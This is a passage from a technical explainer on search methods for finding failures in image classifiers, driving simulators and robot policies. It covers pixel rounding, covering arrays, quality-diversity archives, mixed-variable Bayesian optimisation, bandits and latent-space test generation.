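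A tester can find out which case applies by starting with random draws. If 200 random pictures contain 10 failures, the company has enough to work on and can skip the optimiser. If they contain none, the failure rate is probably below 1.5%, and the scores of those pictures can be used to start a guided search. Any claim that an optimiser works should include a comparison with random search on the same budget.

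### Failures that disappear when the image is saved

A gradient search over pixels treats each pixel value as a real number, usually between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image file stores it as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the search raises a value from 100/255 to 100.4/255, the file still stores 100, and the change is lost. When enough changes are lost, the classifier gives the right answer on the saved image, so a real image could not cause the reported failure.

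In *Taking Care of the Discretization Problem*, Bu, Zhao and colleagues measured this loss on 20 published tools that search for adversarial images or try to verify networks. They counted how often each tool succeeded before and after converting its images' pixel values to whole numbers. Some of the failures found by fourteen of the tools disappeared after the conversion, and eight of those tools lost more than half.

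| Tool | Success with real-valued pixels | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| DBA | 100% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| C&W-L2 | 100% | 10% |
| MIPVerify | 42% | 0% |

The rows show which kind of search is at risk from rounding, but they do not rank the tools, because the models and data sets differ. BIM changes pixels in whole steps, so rounding leaves its pictures unchanged. C&W-L2 looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so its pictures end up only just on the wrong side of the boundary, and a little rounding moves them back. When Bu and colleagues ran BIM in another toolkit, which by default shrinks each successful change until it barely works, the share of successes lost to rounding rose from zero to 90%.

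Verification tools such as MIPVerify can be complete, meaning that they either prove that no failure exists or produce one. But the failures MIPVerify produced were for real-valued inputs, and none of those inputs still caused a failure when saved as an image file.

Bu and colleagues recovered many failures by rounding each pixel up if raising it made the failure more likely, and down otherwise. C&W-L2 then succeeded on 82% of pictures instead of 10%, and L-BFGS on 97% instead of 77%, but DeepFool reached only 36%. This rounding also changed the pictures more, with a mean squared error 1.9 times as high on average. The method needs gradients, so it suits white-box testing. The alternative is to search whole-number images from the start. Bu and colleagues built a black-box search that does this, and it succeeded on nearly 100% of pictures.

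The simplest protection is to save each failing picture, load it again and rerun the model before counting it. Although the company searches angles and distances, it should do this too if its simulator passes real-valued pixels to the detector while the real camera produces whole numbers. Its scene settings need the same check, since a failure at 128.04 degrees is of little use if the simulator's scenario files store whole degrees. The same problem is much worse for language models, because the distance from a point in a continuous space to the nearest real word is far larger than one grey level.

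## Searching choices and ranges together

For the invented vehicle detector, each of the 60 combinations of list choices has three ranges to search, so the tester must decide how many combinations to try and how many tests to run in each. Some methods search the lists first, then the ranges of the most promising combinations. Others keep an archive of the worst case found so far for each combination, or use a single optimiser for both the lists and the ranges.

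### Lists first, then ranges

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) tests a simulated self-driving car in two stages. The car drives along a one-way road lined with vehicles. A pedestrian steps out between two of them, crosses to the far lane and turns back. A neural network detects vehicles and pedestrians in the camera image, and a simple controller brakes or steers away when it predicts a collision.

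Thirteen parameters are discrete: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. Fog is a yes/no choice and the other twelve have five values each. Three parameters are continuous: the car's starting position, the position of one parked vehicle and the pedestrian's walking speed. The search, in a tool called Sim-ATAV, has four steps:

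1. Cut each continuous range into four levels. There are then 5¹² × 2 × 4³, or 31.25 billion, combinations.
2. Run a covering array of 47 tests, which includes all 2,562 pairs of values.
3. Take the test with the most promising score, keep its 13 discrete values fixed, and use simulated annealing to search the three ranges.
4. After at most 50 runs, move to the next most promising test. Stop when the whole search has used 200 simulations.

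After the 47 array tests, 153 simulations remain for annealing, enough for three full searches and the start of a fourth. The discrete values alone have 488 million combinations, so annealing can search almost none of them in depth. This is reasonable only if the array tests identify the combinations worth searching.

### Turning a requirement into a score

Tuncali and colleagues wrote their requirement in *signal temporal logic*, a language for statements about values that change over time. It says that at every moment, if the car is moving, it must not be touching anything or have anything too close in front of it. A few rules turn any such formula into a graded score:

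- "Speed is above 3" scores the speed minus 3, and "not" reverses the sign.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two scores, and "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Always A" takes the lowest score that A has during the run, and "eventually A" takes the highest.

"If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B". Suppose the car counts as moving above 0.1 metres per second, and anything within 0.5 metres in front of it is too close. These limits are invented. The table shows the scores at four separate moments.

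| Moment | Not moving | Not too close | Score (the larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s, pedestrian 3 m ahead | −7.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stopped, pedestrian 0.3 m ahead | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rolling at 0.3 m/s, touching the pedestrian | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 8 m/s, touching the pedestrian | −7.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A run's score is the lowest value it reaches at any moment. The logic can also describe sequences of events. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), Tuncali and colleagues used it to write a rule forbidding three brake releases, each within half a second of the last. After 232 simulations, annealing found a run that broke this rule.

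In the 2018 tests, the controller was so simple and the road so difficult that collisions were easy to find. An engineer would learn little from many of them, because no car could have stopped in time. Tuncali and colleagues therefore looked for what they call glancing cases, in which the car just misses something or hits it very slowly. These lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The search minimises the absolute value of the score, so scores of −0.1 and 0.1 are equally good and a fast collision is a poor result.

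### What the comparison with random search measured

Tuncali and colleagues compared three methods, each with 20 trials of 200 simulations. One drew all 16 parameters at random. Another ran the covering array and then drew random continuous values for the best array tests. The third was the full method with annealing. On average, annealing came closest to a score of zero, the array with random draws came second, and purely random search came last.

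This result shows that the staged search is better at finding one case very close to the boundary, but that measure favours searches that keep refining the same combination of discrete values. Getting a score close to zero takes fine adjustment of positions and speeds, and a random search that changes all 13 discrete values in every test never refines an earlier case. The comparison did not include the number of failures or the number of different combinations that failed. It also did not include whether the best case was a failure, and a score close to zero doesn't settle this because a near-miss that scores 0.01 is a pass.

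The comparison also does not show that covering all the pairs helped. The array method differs from random search both in covering every pair and in then concentrating on a few promising combinations. Tuncali and colleagues did not test starting from 47 random combinations and concentrating on the best of them, which might have done just as well.

### How the first stage can discard a failure

Suppose the company tests each of its 60 combinations once, at 90 degrees, with brightness and distance fixed, and then searches the two that score lowest. The table shows three of the combinations, with invented scores.

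| Combination | Score at 90 degrees | Lowest score at any angle |
|---|---|---|
| White car, fog, city street | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Black car, rain, motorway | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Orange car, snow, forest road | 0.38 | −0.10, between 153 and 162 degrees |

The search drops the orange car in snow because that combination looked safe at the one angle tested. It uses its remaining tests on the white car in fog and the black car in rain, neither of which ever produces a failure, so the company finds no failures.

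A second picture of each combination at 150 degrees would probably have prevented this. If the orange car's score falls gradually towards the failure, it might be 0.04 at 150 degrees, which would put that combination near the top of the list. The first stage should therefore test each combination at several well-separated continuous settings and rank it by its lowest score. Tuncali and colleagues did something similar by including four levels of each range in the array. But a pairwise array is only guaranteed to test each colour with each walking speed, so it may not test every pair of colours at every speed.

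The 2019 tests show that a pass in the first stage can be weak evidence of safety. A pedestrian again stepped out in front of the car. The covering array's 195 tests covered every triple of the four parameters that seemed most important, and every pair of the others. On one requirement, 67 tests failed. Tuncali and colleagues then started annealing from 7 of the tests that had passed, beginning with the one closest to failure, and found 5 more failures in 300 runs. These seven were chosen for their low scores, so the other passing tests were probably safer, but pass-or-fail results alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

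### An archive with a cell for each kind of input

*Quality-diversity search* looks for the worst case of every kind instead of the worst case overall. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, divides the possible inputs into cells and stores the worst-scoring input found so far in each. For the vehicle detector, each of the 60 combinations could be a cell:

1. Run some random settings. In each cell, keep the one with the lowest score.
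2. Pick a filled cell at random, copy its setting and change the copy slightly, for example by turning the car 8 degrees or painting it orange.
3. Run the changed setting. If its cell is empty, or holds a setting with a higher score, store the new one there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Unlike 60 separate searches, this search can use a discovery in one cell to help in another. If the detector does badly on a white car at 155 degrees in snow, step 2 may repaint that car orange and test it at the same angle. The search also never permanently rules out a combination, because a later change can lead back to it.

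*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a classifier of handwritten digits and to a simulated car that steers by camera. Its cells are bands of measured properties, such as how bold a digit is or how many turns a road has. The generator draws each digit from curves and can't set its boldness directly, so the search moves the points that define the curves, produces the picture and then measures how bold it is. In this way, the search fills a grid of discrete cells by making continuous changes to the input. The score for digits is the classifier's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong one.

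Zohdinasab and colleagues chose the properties by asking people to rate 630 digits and 440 roads, then looking for formulas that agreed with the ratings. The number of light pixels had a correlation of 0.67 with how bold people rated the digits. For smoothness, the best formula reached only 0.05, and the raters often disagreed among themselves, so the researchers left it out of the search. Without this check, a cell might not correspond to anything an engineer could recognise.

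### What DeepHyperion found

In one-hour runs on digits, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of properties. In ten-hour runs on the driving task, it found failures in about 10 to 53 cells on average, depending on the pair. It did better than DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs on either side of a failure boundary. On digits, it also did better than DLFuzz, a tool that changes pixels.

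The number of failing cells is a useful measure for a tester who wants variety, but of the three tools only DeepHyperion tries to fill cells. The comparison also depended on which inputs were counted, because DeepJanus reports only a few of those it generates. In a follow-up, *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (2021), Zohdinasab and colleagues also counted the inputs that DeepJanus had discarded. With those included, DeepJanus matched an improved DeepHyperion on two of three pairs of driving properties, but DeepHyperion kept a clear lead on digits.

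The improved version changes how the search picks the next cell. It gives each stored input a contribution score, equal to the number of times its changed copies entered the archive divided by the number of times the search picked it. An input picked four times that produced one successful copy scores 0.25, and an input never picked scores 1. Half of the time, the search favours inputs with high scores, and otherwise it picks at random. The improved version found significantly more failing cells for five of the six pairs of properties. For rotation and discontinuity, it found over 120 more, many of them among strongly tilted digits that the original had never reached.

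The original search had left those cells empty, but they turned out to be full of failures. A cell can also contain failures when every input found there so far has passed. The follow-up compared the archive with the classifier's training data and, for boldness and discontinuity, found failures in about 61 cells where the training data contained only digits that the classifier got right.

### Reading the archive as a map

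The archive also shows which kinds of input fail often. Zohdinasab and colleagues marked a cell as high-risk if more than 80% of the inputs generated for it failed and the lower end of a confidence interval was above 65%. With the usual 95% interval, eight failures in eight tests would just qualify, but nine in ten tests would not. Thin, left-leaning digits formed one such region.

These percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use, and some are less informative than they seem. The clearest high-risk regions for the car were runs in which it drove close to the edge of its lane on average. A run counts as a failure when the car leaves its lane, so this property is nearly the same as the failure criterion. The map that used only properties of the road (the number of turns and the sharpest bend) had no high-risk region. These maps would show an engineer how the car behaves when it fails,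 but not which roads the car should avoid.

A person also has to look at the inputs. Every digit in the experiments started as a 5, and some of the bold failures had strokes that closed into a loop, so they could be read as a 6 or a 9.

The number of cells usually limits this design. Two properties with 25 bands each give 625 cells, and a third with 25 bands raises that to 15,625. The fullest driving map in the first set of experiments had about 112 filled cells. The archive also stores only one input per cell, so if orange cars in snow fail at both 20 and 155 degrees, it keeps only the worse failure. The company should therefore also log every failing test.

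### One surrogate for lists and ranges

To predict the score of an orange car in snow, the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation has to judge how similar that setting is to the ones already tested. For ranges, similarity falls with distance, but this does not work for unordered lists. Ru, Alvi and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Optimisation over Multiple Continuous and Categorical Inputs*, therefore combine two measures:

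k = (1 − λ)(k_list + k_range) + λ · k_list · k_range

Here k_list is the share of list values that two settings have in common, k_range measures how close they are within the ranges, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method fits to the data. With the sum, a bad result for white cars at one angle lowers the prediction at that angle for all colours. The product is large only if the two settings have similar list values and are also close within the ranges, so each combination can have its own pattern.

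Suppose λ = 0.5 and two settings have nearly the same angle, brightness and distance, giving a k_range of 0.9. If they share two of their three list values, k is about 1.08, or 72% of the value for identical settings. If they share none, k is 0.45, or 30%. A test of a white car on a clear city street therefore still helps the surrogate predict the result for an orange car on a snowy forest road. This sharing is important with only 200 slow simulations available, because 60 separate surrogates would have about three tests each.

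The method also has to find the setting that the surrogate rates as most worth testing. With 60 combinations, it can search the ranges for each combination in turn, since this takes no new simulations. For longer lists, *Bayesian Optimization for Mixed-Variable Problems in the Natural Sciences* (2026) describes the usual approach of searching a continuous space and converting each point to a valid mixture of list values and numbers. With a continuous version of one-hot encoding, the detector's three lists could become 12 numbers, one for each option, and the largest number for each list would determine which option is used.

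That paper is aimed at scientific experiments, with choices such as the type of material or the number of layers, and *CatBOX* (2025) addresses the same kind of mixed problem in catalysis. A tester wants many different failures rather than the single best recipe a chemist usually wants, but an optimiser that has found one failure will keep testing around it. The simplest remedy is to remove a combination from the search once it has failed often enough to diagnose.

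The surrogate also biases the search towards wide peaks of error. In *Algorithmic Assurance* (2018), Gopakumar, Gupta and colleagues point out that Bayesian optimisation tends to settle on these peaks and miss narrow ones. They count this as an advantage because a wide region of error is easier to explain and repair, but it is a weakness for a tester who must rule out rare failures.

### Evolution strategies with categories

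*CatCMA* (2024) keeps the bell curve that CMA-ES uses for the ranges and adds a table of probabilities for each list. If most of the low-scoring pictures in a round show snow, the probability of snow rises for the next round. *Challenges of Interaction in Optimizing Mixed Categorical-Continuous Variables* (2025) reports that CatCMA performs better with large numbers of parameters than earlier methods for mixed spaces.

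The 2025 paper also addresses a weakness this approach has when the best continuous value depends on the category. Suppose the detector fails on white cars near 30 degrees and on orange cars near 150, and the search uses one bell curve to choose angles for both colours. If the curve settles near 30 degrees, later orange cars are tested near that angle and pass, so the probability of orange falls and the search stops finding that failure. If the curve stays wide enough to include both angles, half of the tests pair a colour with the wrong angle.

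One of the paper's remedies replaces the continuous value with a rule. The optimiser searches for the numbers in a formula such as "30 degrees, plus 120 if the car is orange", rather than for a single angle. The paper covers only yes/no choices. A formula for all 60 combinations would have many more numbers to learn, so the company might as well run separate searches.

### Bandits that choose the category

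A *bandit* algorithm repeatedly chooses from a list of options and learns only the reward of the option it picked. In a mixed search, it can choose the combination, while a continuous optimiser chooses the angle, brightness and distance. Gopakumar and colleagues designed a method of this kind, EXP3BO, specifically for testing machine-learning models. Each option has its own surrogate, and its reward is the largest error found there so far. With C options, the chance of picking option c is

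p_c = (1 − η) · w_c / Σw + η / C

where w_c is a weight that grows with the option's rewards and η is the share of tests that go to options picked evenly at random. They set η to √(C ln C / ((e − 1)T)) for a budget of T tests. For 60 combinations and 2,000 pictures, η is 0.27, so each combination receives at least nine pictures on average, however safe it looks. The staged search has no such minimum after its first stage.

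Gopakumar and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the gap between the worst error and the worst one found shrinks faster under their method than if the tester divides the budget equally. Because the proof compares only upper limits, it does not guarantee a better result on every problem. These limits can also be loose. Ru and colleagues also use the EXP3 bandit and quote its standard guarantee that, over T choices among N options with rewards of at most 1, it loses no more than 2.63√(TN ln N) compared with always choosing the best option. For 2,000 pictures and 60 combinations, this limit is 1,843 out of a possible 2,000, which guarantees almost nothing. If the choice is only among the four kinds of weather, the limit is 277.

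So a bandit works best with a short list. The company could use it to choose only the weather, and draw colour and background at random. The bandit also has a milder form of the staged search's problem. If a combination fails only in a narrow range that the search hasn't found yet, its rewards are low and the bandit rarely tests it. And since the reward is the worst result so far, it never falls, so the bandit keeps returning to a combination even after the optimiser has nothing more to find there.

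### Tree search above a continuous optimiser

For tests that run over time, a tree search can replace the bandit. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested the model of a car's automatic transmission that also appears in the ARCH-COMP comparison. They divided each run into five periods and the throttle and brake ranges into 15 regions. The tree search picks a region for each period, and an optimiser such as CMA-ES then searches for exact values inside it. These regions are parts of ranges, but the tree search could choose items from a list in the same way.

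One of their requirements, that the car's speed stays below 100 for the first 29 seconds or above 65 in the last second, shows why the extra layer helps. To break it, the car must go fast and then brake hard. The score for an "or" is the larger of the scores for its two parts. If the car peaks at 98 and its lowest speed in the last second is 90, those scores are 2 and 25, so the overall score is 25. Raising the peak to 99 doesn't change that. The score therefore doesn't guide an optimiser towards higher speeds, although the car must go faster to break the requirement.

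The table shows how many of ten trials broke each requirement within 15 minutes. The first row is the requirement just described.

| To break the requirement | Random | CMA-ES alone | Tree search with CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast, then brake hard | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Drop suddenly from high to low engine speed | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Be in third gear at low speed | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Keep a fuel controller off its target for four seconds | 10 | 3 | 7 |

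Tree search improved on CMA-ES in all four cases, but it was slower. Its successful runs on the first requirement took 787 seconds on average, compared with 209 for CMA-ES alone. Zhang and colleagues also tuned its settings to do well across these requirements, whereas a tester with a new system would have to guess the right settings. In the last two rows, random search succeeded in every run. For the third-gear requirement, the score is flat until the car is in third gear, so the optimiser has no slope to follow at the start.

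### Dividing the budget between breadth and depth

Suppose the company uses its longer lists, with 14,400 combinations, and can afford 2,000 pictures. A share q of the combinations can fail, and in those, a random angle, brightness and distance causes a failure with probability r. If it takes k random pictures of each combination it tries, the expected number of failing combinations it finds is

(2,000 / k) · q · (1 − (1 − r)ᵏ)

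With q = 10% and r = 5%, testing one picture per combination finds 10 failing combinations on average, testing 20 per combination finds 6.4, and testing 100 per combination finds 2. As long as untried combinations remain and the tests within each combination are random, spreading the tests over more combinations always finds more failing ones.

A deep search can do better than single pictures only if the optimiser learns from its tests. When a combination contains failures, a search of k tests must find one with a probability greater than k · r. At r = 5%, a 20-test search would have to succeed every time just to equal 20 single pictures. At r = 0.1%, it would have to succeed only 2% of the time. Deep search therefore suits narrow failures that the score can guide the optimiser towards, and wastes tests on wide ones.

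The company doesn't know q or r in advance, but it can compare the two stages as it goes. In the 2019 driving tests, the covering array produced about 34 failures per 100 runs, and annealing produced between 2 and 4, depending on the requirement. These rates understate the array's advantage, because Tuncali and colleagues scored the same 195 array runs against all three requirements, whereas annealing needed 300 new runs for each. To find the most failures in those tests, a tester should have kept widening the search. Annealing was worth running only to find failures in settings close to tests that had passed.

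When there are fewer combinations than tests, the company can start wide and narrow the search in rounds. For the original 60 combinations and 2,000 pictures, it could proceed as follows:

1. Take 10 pictures of every combination, spread over the three ranges. This uses 600.
2. Keep the 30 combinations with the lowest scores and take 20 more of each, which uses another 600.
3. Keep the lowest 15 and take 40 more of each, for another 600.
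4. Spend the last 200 on random pictures of the 30 combinations dropped after step 1.

The final 15 combinations get 70 pictures each. Steps 2 and 3 can use an optimiser, and 60 pictures are enough for eight rounds of CMA-ES. If the model fails several times on a combination's random draws in step 1, that combination needs no further search, and the company can give its place to another.

Step 4 protects against the mistake with the orange car. If a dropped combination fails in 5% of its settings, the first 10 pictures have a 40% chance of showing a failure, and the extra pictures raise this to about 57%. Because this still leaves about a 43% chance of missing the problem, the company should report how many pictures each combination received and not describe the dropped ones as safe.

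A limit on the number of tests per combination, like the 50 in Sim-ATAV, prevents a combination that comes close to failing but never fails from using up the simulation budget. When simulations are slow and the lists of discrete values are long, testing every combination even once is impossible, so a covering array has to replace the first round. The tester can then run the array again with new continuous values before searching any combination in depth. Four passes through Tuncali and colleagues' 47 tests would take 188 of their 200 simulations and try every pair of discrete values with four or more sets of continuous values.

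## Turning discrete choices into a learned continuous space

One-hot encoding treats all colours as equally different, so a failure on orange cars gives the search no information about red ones. An embedding is meant to capture such similarities. A neural network assigns each item a list of numbers, and training places items that should behave alike close together. Objects and backgrounds then have neighbours, as angles do, so a continuous search can move between them and perhaps reach conditions that nobody listed.

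A simulator can render a brightness of 0.55 as easily as 0.5, but a point halfway between "city street" and "forest road" is a list of numbers that must first be converted into a scene. RoboMD, a method for testing robots, cannot do this conversion, so it predicts what would happen at such points. Image generators can turn any point into a picture, but the picture may not match its label.

### How RoboMD builds its space

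Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, looked for conditions under which robot arms fail at tasks such as lifting a cube. They tested manipulation policies, which are neural networks that turn camera pictures into arm movements. The lifting task had 21 variations: four cube colours, four table colours, three cube sizes, two table sizes, four robot colours and four kinds of lighting. Trials on a physical arm are slow and can damage things, so RoboMD learns from a limited set of recorded attempts and predicts the outcomes of others.

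Each recorded attempt has a picture, a short description such as "Change the can color to red", and a label of success or failure. One network processes the picture and another the text, and a further layer combines their outputs into 512 numbers. These numbers are the attempt's position in the space. Training teaches the network to predict success or failure from the position, and a *contrastive loss* arranges the positions. For two attempts at distance d, this loss is

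- d, if both succeeded or both failed;
- max(0, m − d), if one succeeded and the other failed,

where m is a fixed margin. With m = 1, two failures 0.3 apart add 0.3 to the loss, so training pulls them together. A failure and a success 0.3 apart add 0.7, and training pushes them away from each other until the distance reaches 1.

The contrastive loss depends only on outcomes. If the robot fails with a red table and also fails under green light, training moves those two attempts closer together in the learned space, even though the images look nothing alike. Closeness in this space therefore reflects having the same outcome at least as much as looking similar.

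Sagar and colleagues checked how well the network separates the variations by comparing its table of pairwise similarities with an ideal table in which each variation resembles only itself. The mean squared error was 0.18 for the full design and 0.62 to 0.84 when they left out the text, the contrastive loss or both. But a space that reached this ideal would be equivalent to one-hot encoding, so the result for one variation could not help predict the result for another.

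### How the search moves

The search uses *proximal policy optimisation*, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves an agent's behaviour in small, stable steps. At each step the agent proposes a point, which is again a list of 512 numbers. The training program finds the nearest labelled attempt and uses its outcome to set the reward:

- For a failure, K_f / (1 + penalty) − 5N.
- For a success, −K_s / (horizon × (1 + penalty)).

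K_f and K_s are constants, the horizon is the length of a run, and N is the number of times in a row the agent has repeated itself. The penalty grows with distance from the labelled attempts. If K_f is 100, a proposal that exactly matches a labelled failure gets a reward of 100, one with a penalty of 1 gets 50, and one with a penalty of 4 gets 20. The agent therefore gets the most reward by staying close to failures already in the data.

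After training, the tester can assess a new condition by embedding its picture and description. The agent's proposals follow a bell curve in the 512-dimensional embedding space, and the tester treats conditions where the curve is higher as more likely to make the model fail. A bell curve has only one peak, so from any given starting point the agent ranks conditions by their distance from a single centre.

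If the tester supplies a list of variations, the agent picks from it. It might make the table black, set the light to 50%, then change the table's size, and so on until the robot fails. This is close to the deep Q-network search over a list of picture changes, but with a different learning algorithm. The trained agent gives each variation a probability, which Sagar and colleagues interpret as its likelihood of failure. But the probabilities have to add up to 1, so they only rank the variations. If the robot failed every time under all 21 variations, an agent that treated them equally would give each one 4.8%.

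### How well the predictions did

In the main comparison, each method received 500 pairs of attempts, each with one success and one failure, and had to rank the failure as riskier. Guessing would be right half the time. RoboMD was right on 82.3%, 84.0% and 76.0% of pairs in three simulated tasks. The best vision-language model, GPT-4o with five worked examples, averaged 54.3%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the gap mostly shows the value of RoboMD's training data, which consisted of labelled attempts by the same robot policy.

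A more informative baseline would have been the embedding network's own prediction of success or failure, which it learns to make before the search begins. If the network ranks the pairs equally well, the reinforcement learning does not improve accuracy.

RoboMD was less accurate on 21 variations that were missing from its training, at 61%, 68%, 74% and 80% in four simulated tasks. With only 21 variations, guessing can easily reach 61%, and if the robot failed on 14 of them, always answering "failure" would score 67%.

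Sagar and colleagues also tested whether RoboMD could correctly rank an unseen condition among known ones by risk. On a real arm, it correctly ranked bread, which it had not seen, as riskier than a red cube, a milk carton and a Sprite can. In the four simulated tasks, the unseen condition was a black table, which was exactly as risky as a red table and riskier than green light. RoboMD was right each time, but this test is easy because, once the two known conditions are in order, a random position for the black table is right two times in three.

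The strongest result concerns repair. Sagar and colleagues retrained a cube-lifting policy on different selections of failures.

| Data for retraining | Size | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.9% |
| Failures that RoboMD ranked highest | 1.29 GB | 92.8% |
| Three failures | 1.29 GB | 75.4% |
| Five failures | 2.15 GB | 81.3% |
| Six failures | 2.58 GB | 64.8% |
| All failures | 9.00 GB | 85.5% |

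RoboMD's selection did better than the full set of failures with a seventh of the data, and beat another selection of the same size by 17 points. The drop from five failures to six suggests that results vary considerably with the selection or from run to run, so the 7-point lead over the full set is less certain. The experiment shows that RoboMD can choose well among failures the testers had already recorded, but it does not test whether the method finds new ones.

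### What the search can reach

During training, the agent learns from recorded attempts instead of running the robot at new points. In an example from slides by Sagar and colleagues, when the agent picks "Fanta", the program looks up the recorded attempt with the Fanta and rewards the agent if that attempt failed. This lookup divides the space into regions, one around each labelled attempt, and every point in a region has the same outcome. With 200 labelled attempts, the agent can learn at most 200 outcomes, however long it searches.

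Suppose the vehicle company builds such a space from 200 labelled pictures and wants to know about silver cars, which are not on its list. It first has to render a silver car, because the method cannot turn a point in the space back into a scene. If the nearest labelled pictures show white cars that the detector found, the method will probably predict that the detector will find the silver car too. But silver paint might reflect the sky and hide the car, and the company could not have learned that from the labelled pictures. The method can extend a known failure to similar conditions, but it is unreliable for predicting failures with a new cause.

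Sagar and colleagues suggest using the distance to the nearest labelled attempt to measure confidence. This helps when a new condition lands far from all the labelled attempts. But training the network to place attempts with the same outcome close together also teaches it to ignore differences that had no effect in the labelled data. If reflections never changed the outcome in that data, a reflective car may land among the passes and look like a safe prediction.

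They also prove that a search of this kind can locate the boundary between success and failure to within ε, using a number of trials that grows only polynomially in 1/ε. The proof assumes that the predicted failure probabilities are accurate and change gradually across the space, which a tester would have to establish for new conditions. It also assumes a bonus for exploring uncertain points, which the training reward does not include.

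The direct evidence for gradual change is a sweep of five pictures in which a red light gets weaker. The robot fails in the two brightest and succeeds in the other three. Distance from the first picture in the learned space rises with each picture, from 0 to 0.22, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.67, so the space keeps the five light levels in order. But the steps between neighbouring pictures are uneven, at 0.22, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.11, and the largest is where failure turns into success. The contrastive loss alone would produce such a jump. Light intensity is also already a continuous range, so a tester could have searched it without an embedding. The sweep doesn't show whether the space is smooth between discrete choices such as a milk carton and a loaf of bread.

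*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) also predicts robot failures, but it starts by making pictures of the new conditions. The testers name the factors, an image editor follows written instructions to add them to ordinary camera pictures, and an anomaly detector predicts how much the robot's performance will drop. The result is still a prediction, but an engineer can look at the picture and set up the same scene for the real robot.

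### How an image generator turns a point into a test

A *variational autoencoder* has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into a picture. Each list is a point in the generator's *latent space*. During training, the encoder maps each picture to a small cloud of points, and the decoder must rebuild the picture from a random point in that cloud, so neighbouring points usually decode to similar pictures. In a conditional version, the decoder also receives a label, such as "stop sign", which sets what the picture shows, so the latent numbers can describe lighting, blur and size.

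A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a label or a written prompt. The starting noise is the latent point. Its pictures are usually better than a variational autoencoder's, but they take longer to make. In tests by Maryam and colleagues, one ImageNet picture took 12 milliseconds with a variational autoencoder and 1.9 seconds with a diffusion model. Their search rendered 25 pictures per round for up to 250 rounds, so a full-length search needed about 75 seconds of rendering with the autoencoder and 3.4 hours with the diffusion model.

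In either case, the search changes the latent numbers, renders the picture, runs the classifier and uses the classifier's confidence as the graded score. Unlike RoboMD's search, this one runs the system under test on every point it tries.

### Gradient search against random points

*Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) searched the latent space of a conditional variational autoencoder. For German traffic signs, the space had 16 dimensions. Each test started at a random point and took 20 gradient steps, moving each latent number by at most 0.5. A test counted as a failure if the classifier's answer differed from the label given to the decoder.

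| Classifier | Failure rate, random points | Failure rate, gradient search | Failures expected in 21 random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, plain network | 7.8% | 75.9% | 1.63 |
| Traffic signs, more accurate network | 1.7% | 44.2% | 0.37 |
| Digits, plain network | 0.21% | 14.7% | 0.04 |
| Digits, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.9% | 0.07 |

Speth and colleagues report that their search found 10 to 75 times as many failures as random points did, for the same number of finished tests. But each gradient-search test renders and classifies 21 pictures, one at each of its 20 steps and one at the end, while a random test uses only one. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the number of failures expected from 21 random points.

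For the same number of pictures, random points would find about twice as many failures as gradient search on the plain traffic-sign network (1.63 against 0.76). Gradient search finds slightly more on the more accurate network and more than three times as many on digits. This comparison still favours gradient search, because it leaves out the backward passes that calculate the slopes.

The failure rate also depends on the range searched. When Speth and colleagues doubled the range from which they drew random points, the failure rate on traffic signs rose from 7.9% to 32.8%. They point out that latent points far from the centre can decode into unrealistic pictures, so some of the extra failures are probably due to the generator.

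To check whether the method could find a known weakness, they trained a faulty traffic-sign classifier by mislabeling 10% of the training pictures, choosing only ones with bright backgrounds. They then grouped the failing tests for one sign by their latent positions. One group of 385 tests had a bright background in its central picture and lay 0.41 from the average position of bright-background pictures. For the normal classifier, every group was more than 1.09 away. Grouping failures in latent space can therefore help an engineer find their cause.

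However, the generator's own training data included bright backgrounds. Speth and colleagues say that their method cannot discover failures that the training data does not contain or that the generator cannot represent. Like a list, a learned space can produce only some inputs, but nobody can inspect the space to see which ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the decoded pictures were too blurred to test a classifier.

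### Label drift

*Label drift* occurs when a search changes a picture so much that its label is no longer correct. It spoiled most of Sinvad's pictures of the house number 5. Byun and colleagues describe a latent space for handwritten digits in which fours and nines overlap in one area, so a point there may decode to a picture that looks like both.

The score encourages drift because, when a search starts from a 4, it rewards lower classifier confidence in "4", and an easy way to lower that confidence is to turn the image into a 9. Giving the decoder the label makes drift less likely but does not prevent it. Keeping the search close to the centre of the latent space does not prevent it either, since two classes can overlap there too.

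In Maryam and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, all three kinds of generator fooled the classifier from every usable starting picture when the search took larger steps. Their failure rates were therefore the same, but people's judgments clearly differed between them. The third generator in the table is a generative adversarial network, which learns to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

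| Generator | Reported failures | Valid according to people | Valid and still the original class | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| Generative adversarial network | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| Diffusion model | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |

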